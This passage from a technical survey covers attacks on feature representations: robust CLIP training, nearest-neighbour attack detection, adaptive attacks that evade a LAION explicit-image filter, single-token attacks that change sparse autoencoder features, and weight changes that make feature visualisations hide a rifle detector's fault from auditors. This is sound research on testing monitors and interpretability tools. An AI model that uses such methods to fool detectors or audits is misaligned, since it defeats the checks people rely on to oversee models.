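with α set to 0.2 or 0.5. The perturbed vectors don't usually correspond to any real word. Replacing one word with another probably moves a vector much further than this budget allows, so success against these attacks is weak evidence of resistance to changes in the wording.

Training against attacks on a later stage can change the representation more than training against attacks on the input. Feather and colleagues trained speech-recognition networks whose first stage is a fixed calculation of how loud each frequency is over time. Training against attacks on either the sound wave or the output of this first stage made the networks more robust. The researchers also built new sounds to match the networks' later activations, and people recognised more of the words when the networks had been trained against attacks on the first stage's output.

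Croce and colleagues used FARE, a method that changes the pixels but measures the damage in the embedding:

minimise over φ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂² ].

φ_orig is the original image encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy in training. The copy learns to give attacked images the embeddings that the original gives clean ones. Training needs no labels, and because the embeddings stay close to the originals, programs built on CLIP can use the new encoder directly.

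In one test, Croce and colleagues labelled images as safe or sexually explicit by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. They then changed explicit images by up to 8/255 to move their embeddings towards those of safe ones. The method still correctly labelled 4.2% of the attacked images with ordinary CLIP and 82.8% with the robust version. Robust CLIP was less accurate on unaltered safe images, at 92.2% compared with 95.4% for ordinary CLIP.

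### Detecting attacks by their neighbours

Another defence leaves the network's weights unchanged and checks its feature vectors for signs of an attack. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* takes an input's vector at each layer and finds the 75 training examples with the closest vectors. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours that disagree:

a(x, j) = sum over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j.

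For each label j, the system counts the neighbours that disagree and compares this count with the counts for a set of correctly labelled images kept aside for the purpose. The credibility of label j is the share of those images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours. For example, if 60 neighbours disagree and 3% of the set have 60 or more, the credibility is 3%. The system chooses the most credible label, and if even that label has low credibility, the input may be an attack.

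The table gives the network's accuracy on attacked images with and without the neighbour check. The repeated version of FGSM resembles PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small L2 change.

| Attack | Digits: alone | Digits: with neighbours | House numbers: alone | House numbers: with neighbours | Traffic signs: alone | Traffic signs: with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% | 12.3% | 22.3% |
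| Repeated FGSM | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The method works best against the Carlini–Wagner attack, probably because small L2 attacks often leave most neighbours in the correct class. It often mislabels inputs altered by the other attacks, though most of its wrong labels have low credibility.

None of these attacks is designed to change an input's neighbours, but a feature adversary is. The same paper therefore tested an attacker who knows the defence and its training data. For each input, the attacker found the image from another class with the closest vector at the first layer the defence checks, then altered the input to match that vector. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house numbers with a budget of 0.1.

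The paper argues that many of the successful images had become ambiguous or showed the wrong digit, so a person might make the same mistake. This is plausible because a budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and features in early layers are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. But the attack targeted only one layer and one guide image. An attack aimed at the neighbours in every layer might succeed more often, so the two success rates are better read as minimum estimates of the weakness.

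### When the attacker knows about the detector

A detector that reads feature vectors computes an alarm score D(x) from the input, and an attacker who knows how it works can include that score in the search:

minimise over δ: loss(x + δ, target label) + c · D(x + δ).

The first term pushes the classifier toward the wrong label, the second helps the input avoid detection, and c sets the balance between them. If the detector is also a neural network, the attacker can use both its gradient and the classifier's to find which pixels to change. A test with attacks that ignore the detector can't measure how well it withstands attacks designed to evade it.

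Croce and colleagues measured the difference for a detector of sexually explicit images, which has the same weakness although it isn't designed to detect adversarial examples. The detector is a small classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input, and the organisation LAION used it to filter a public collection of billions of images. It detected 99.6% of unaltered explicit images, 28.2% of attacked images when the attacker knew CLIP but not the classifier, and none when the attacker knew both.

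Robust CLIP's 82.8% detection rate also comes from a test in which the attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled collection. An attacker who knew both could aim for specific safe images in that collection, which might lower the detection rate.

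## Can the tools that interpret feature vectors be fooled?

A sparse autoencoder describes a feature vector by the few dictionary features that are active in it. An attacker who changes that description can mislead anyone who relies on it, even if the model's answer stays the same. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the description an attacker can change by altering a single token.

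They used public autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and paired short texts on unrelated subjects, such as business and sports headlines. After each text they added the words "The previous sentence is about" and took the feature vector at the last token. To compare two texts, they listed the k most active features of each and computed

overlap = (number of features on both lists) / k,

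where k is the number of features active for the unrelated text. If k is 100 and 28 features are on both lists, the overlap is 28%. The attacker could aim at the whole pattern or at one feature, and could either imitate the unrelated text (a targeted attack) or just move away from the original (an untargeted one).

| Attack | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, whole pattern | Match the unrelated text's features | Overlap with that text nearly doubled |
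| Untargeted, whole pattern | Lose the original text's features | Overlap with the original fell to 20–30% |
| Targeted, single feature | Switch one feature to its state in the unrelated text | Most of the chosen features changed |
| Untargeted, single feature | Switch off a strong feature or switch on a very weak one | Switching off mostly worked, switching on consistently failed |

Attacks that tried to switch a feature off succeeded about 90% of the time. This figure is an average over attacks on each token in the text and an attack that added a token at the end, so it doesn't depend on finding one especially sensitive word.

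Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the last row to dead features, which no input activates, so the failures are not evidence of robustness. Dead features are common, as Templeton and colleagues found in their largest dictionary.

### What should a changed word do?

An image attack counts only if the correct label stays the same, but nobody knows the correct list of features for a sentence. In one example, the headline "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and its feature overlap with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj rose from 27% to 61%. Some of the features should change because the new headline has a different meaning and "defenses" is also a sports word.

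As a control, Li and colleagues asked another language model to replace one word in each text with a synonym, in 50 different ways. Even these harmless changes reduced the average overlap with the original to between 66% and 73%, depending on the autoencoder. The untargeted attacks should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 70%, not 100%, though they still reduced the overlap far more than the synonyms did.

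The single-feature results are more convincing. The attacks usually switched features off, while synonyms never switched any of the chosen features on or off. The attacks also worked on features with clear, consistent labels in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, switching them off on sentences that normally activate them strongly.

### Is the model or the autoencoder fragile?

If one token changes most of the active features, the model's own feature vector may have changed just as much. To check, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's vectors, each to detect one broad property, such as whether a headline was about business. On attacked texts, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks left the model's representation largely intact and that the autoencoders are fragile.

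The probes are weak support for that conclusion. A probe measures movement only along its own direction, so the vector could move a long way in other directions and the probe would still classify it as a business headline. The vector must have moved at least a little, because the autoencoder computes its features from the vector alone and those features changed. A more informative test would measure how far an attack moves the vector compared with substituting a synonym.

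*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against the autoencoder, using ordinary paraphrases rather than attacks. The TopK autoencoders in the study score every dictionary entry, keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 0.90, 0.52 and 0.51. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 0.50 and 0.52, the third feature replaces the second in the description, although the scores have hardly changed.

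Huang and colleagues measured how often a feature active for a text stayed active for its paraphrase. In GPT-2, this rate for rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors) depended on k.

| Features kept (k) | Rare features that stay active |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Dictionary size made little difference. Increasing k also improved the reconstruction, so an autoencoder can score better on the standard test while its description becomes less stable. The features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time, as the explanation predicts.

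Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that keeps a text's active features above the closest competing features when the wording changes. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. With the same penalty, the share rose by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 but fell by 0.8 in Gemma 2, so the penalty does not help every model.

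This mechanism can't fully explain the attacks on Gemma 2 either. Li and colleagues' Gemma autoencoders give each feature its own threshold, so features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Their Llama autoencoder does use TopK, and it had the lowest overlap after a synonym, at 66%. That fits the explanation, but one autoencoder is weak evidence.

Some instability may also be harmless if the features describe wording as well as meaning. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) collects texts that activate a feature, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of the new texts also activate it. Even some features with an obvious interpretation score low. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant context or wrapping a prompt in extra instructions changes the active features more than small edits to punctuation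 or single words do. Anyone comparing two lists of features should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Important changes that barely register

An autoencoder can also respond too little. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of a medical record that says a patient received 3 doses and another that says 8. A reader needs to tell them apart, but the autoencoder may give them nearly the same feature strengths. If z and z′ are the lists of strengths before and after a change, the response is

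D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖.

Balogh measured this for pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a number, a negation or a typing error. For K pairs of the same kind, with average response D̄, he calculated how unequal the responses are:

V = (sum over all i and j of |D_i − D_j|) / (2K²D̄).

Responses of 0.1 and 0.3 give V = 0.25, and two responses of 0.2 give V = 0. Two responses of 0.001 also give V = 0, so a low V does not guarantee that the autoencoder detects anything. Balogh therefore also tracked the average of the weakest fifth of the responses.

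Adding V to the training loss raised that average for all sixteen kinds of change in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and barely affected reconstruction. Two other common training objectives did not change the average, which suggests that neither good reconstruction nor sparsity makes an autoencoder respond to the changes that matter.

The negation test gives the clearest evidence that the fault lies in the tool rather than the model, because the autoencoder lost some information that the model had. Balogh trained probes to detect negation and tested them on sentence patterns absent from their training data. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random sentence with a negation above a random sentence without one, so guessing would score 0.5. In Qwen 2.5, a probe on the model's own vectors scored 1.00, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the standard autoencoder's features and 0.91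 for one on the retrained autoencoder's features.

It is unclear how much a large autoencoder would lose, because Balogh's dictionaries had 4,096 entries, while those used by Templeton and colleagues had millions. In one test, where the task was to tell left from right in chest X-ray reports, retraining made the probe on Gemma 2's features less confident in its weakest cases. The other two models showed no clear change.

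### A picture that does not match the neuron

Researchers often interpret a neuron in an image network through feature visualisation. They start from noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron is as active as possible, then look at the resulting picture. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that the network's owner can make this picture unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs.

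Their first method exploits the fact that visualisations look nothing like photographs, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small classifier whose output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. Let f be the activation of a neuron that detects feathers and d that of one that detects doughnuts. With a large constant k, a simple version of their circuit computes

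a = ReLU(f − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(d − kE).

Suppose f = 5, d = 2 and k = 100. For a photograph, the second term is ReLU(2 − 100) = 0, so a = 5 and the new neuron acts as a feather detector. For a visualisation, the first term is 0 and a = 2, so the search makes a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

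An inspector could find the extra circuit by examining the network's design. The second method is harder to spot because it needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive on photographs and respond only to the much larger activations that visualisations produce. With these units added, the visualisations of all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

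In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) changed only the network's weights, not its design. Their training reshapes a neuron's response to unnatural inputs so that the visualization search leads to a picture they chose, while a second term in the loss keeps responses to photographs close to the original ones. They tried this on a weapon detector they had trained to label assault rifles as harmless. The picture for the direction that detects rifles became a penguin, so an auditor who looked only at the pictures would have missed the fault, even though the direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly.

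### Are real photographs a safer check?

Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the photographs that activate a neuron most. For the altered rifle direction, none of the top 100 showed a penguin. This check works against their own attack because they designed it to preserve responses to photographs, but other attacks change which photographs rank highest. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet so that different photographs activated the neurons of one layer most, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed the top photographs and the synthetic pictures together.

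The later attack changed which images activated a neuron most strongly, but the overall ranking of images by activation stayed fairly similar. Checking photographs from the whole range of activations should therefore be harder to fool than checking only the top ten, though an attacker could presumably design for that too.

All these attacks require control over the network's weights, and Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone will have reason to use them in practice. But they argue that feature visualisations are unreliable even for networks that nobody has tampered with. In an unaltered Inception-V1, they measured how similarly each layer responded to a photograph of a class and to the visualisation of that class, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds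 of the layers, which means those layers responded about as differently to a cat photograph and the "cat" visualisation as to photographs of a cat and a pizza.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what feature visualisations can guarantee. A visualisation at best shows where a function is highest. On the range from 0 to 1, x and x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and maximum at 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003. They show that, if nothing else is known about a neural network, no method of interpreting its highest and lowest points can guarantee a better prediction of its output elsewhere than guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that most visualisations mislead. They recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a network and then confirming those ideas with other methods.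 They advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network that someone else trained.

### Using attacks to find a network's mistakes

Attacks can also help researchers understand a network. Most adversarial changes look like noise, so a person can't learn much from them. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for a single change that pushes many different images towards one class. Details that work for only one image tend to drop out, and the change begins to show recognisable parts of the target object, even in networks without adversarial training. Akhtar and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary networks' features are closer to human ones than noisy attacks suggest. But their method also strengthens the parts of the change that most activate deep layers, which may explain some of the visible structure.

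Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made attacks that a person can see and describe. They changed the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the result would contain shapes and textures like those in real pictures. The generator produced a patch, which they inserted into photographs. If G(δ) is the patch that results from a change δ inside the generator, they looked for the δ that solves

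minimise E[ loss(photograph with G(δ) inserted, target class) ] + penalty for fine-grained noise.

The average E covers many photographs, positions and distortions such as blurring and rotation. A patch that succeeds under all of these can't depend on the exact pixels of one picture. In a separate test, the researchers printed ten of their best patches and photographed them beside everyday objects. The average confidence in the target class was still 31%.

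One set of patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network associates a bee next to coloured balls with the class "fly". But the patches might have worked because of a pattern that people can't see. To rule this out, Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light from an ordinary photograph into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence. The mistake therefore didn't require a hidden pattern, and the researchers had understood it well enough to reproduce it with a photograph of a real object.

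They also generated pictures that activate the "fly" output as strongly as possible, without starting from bees. These showed little sign of traffic lights. A standard visualisation shows what activates the "fly" output in general, whereas the attack finds what changes the network's classification from bee to fly, and the two may be quite different. In another case, the patches suggested that adding a blue object would make the network classify an Indian elephant as African, and pasting one in had that effect.

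These examples don't show how common such associations are. For most pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects and displayed the six of 50 photographs in which the chosen object worked best. A person also had to look at the patches and guess which real object they resembled. The method can find and confirm a mistake, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a network has none.

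Once researchers have found such a weakness, they can use adversarial training against it. Casper and colleagues did this for five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. The network's accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points on sets that included attacked images.
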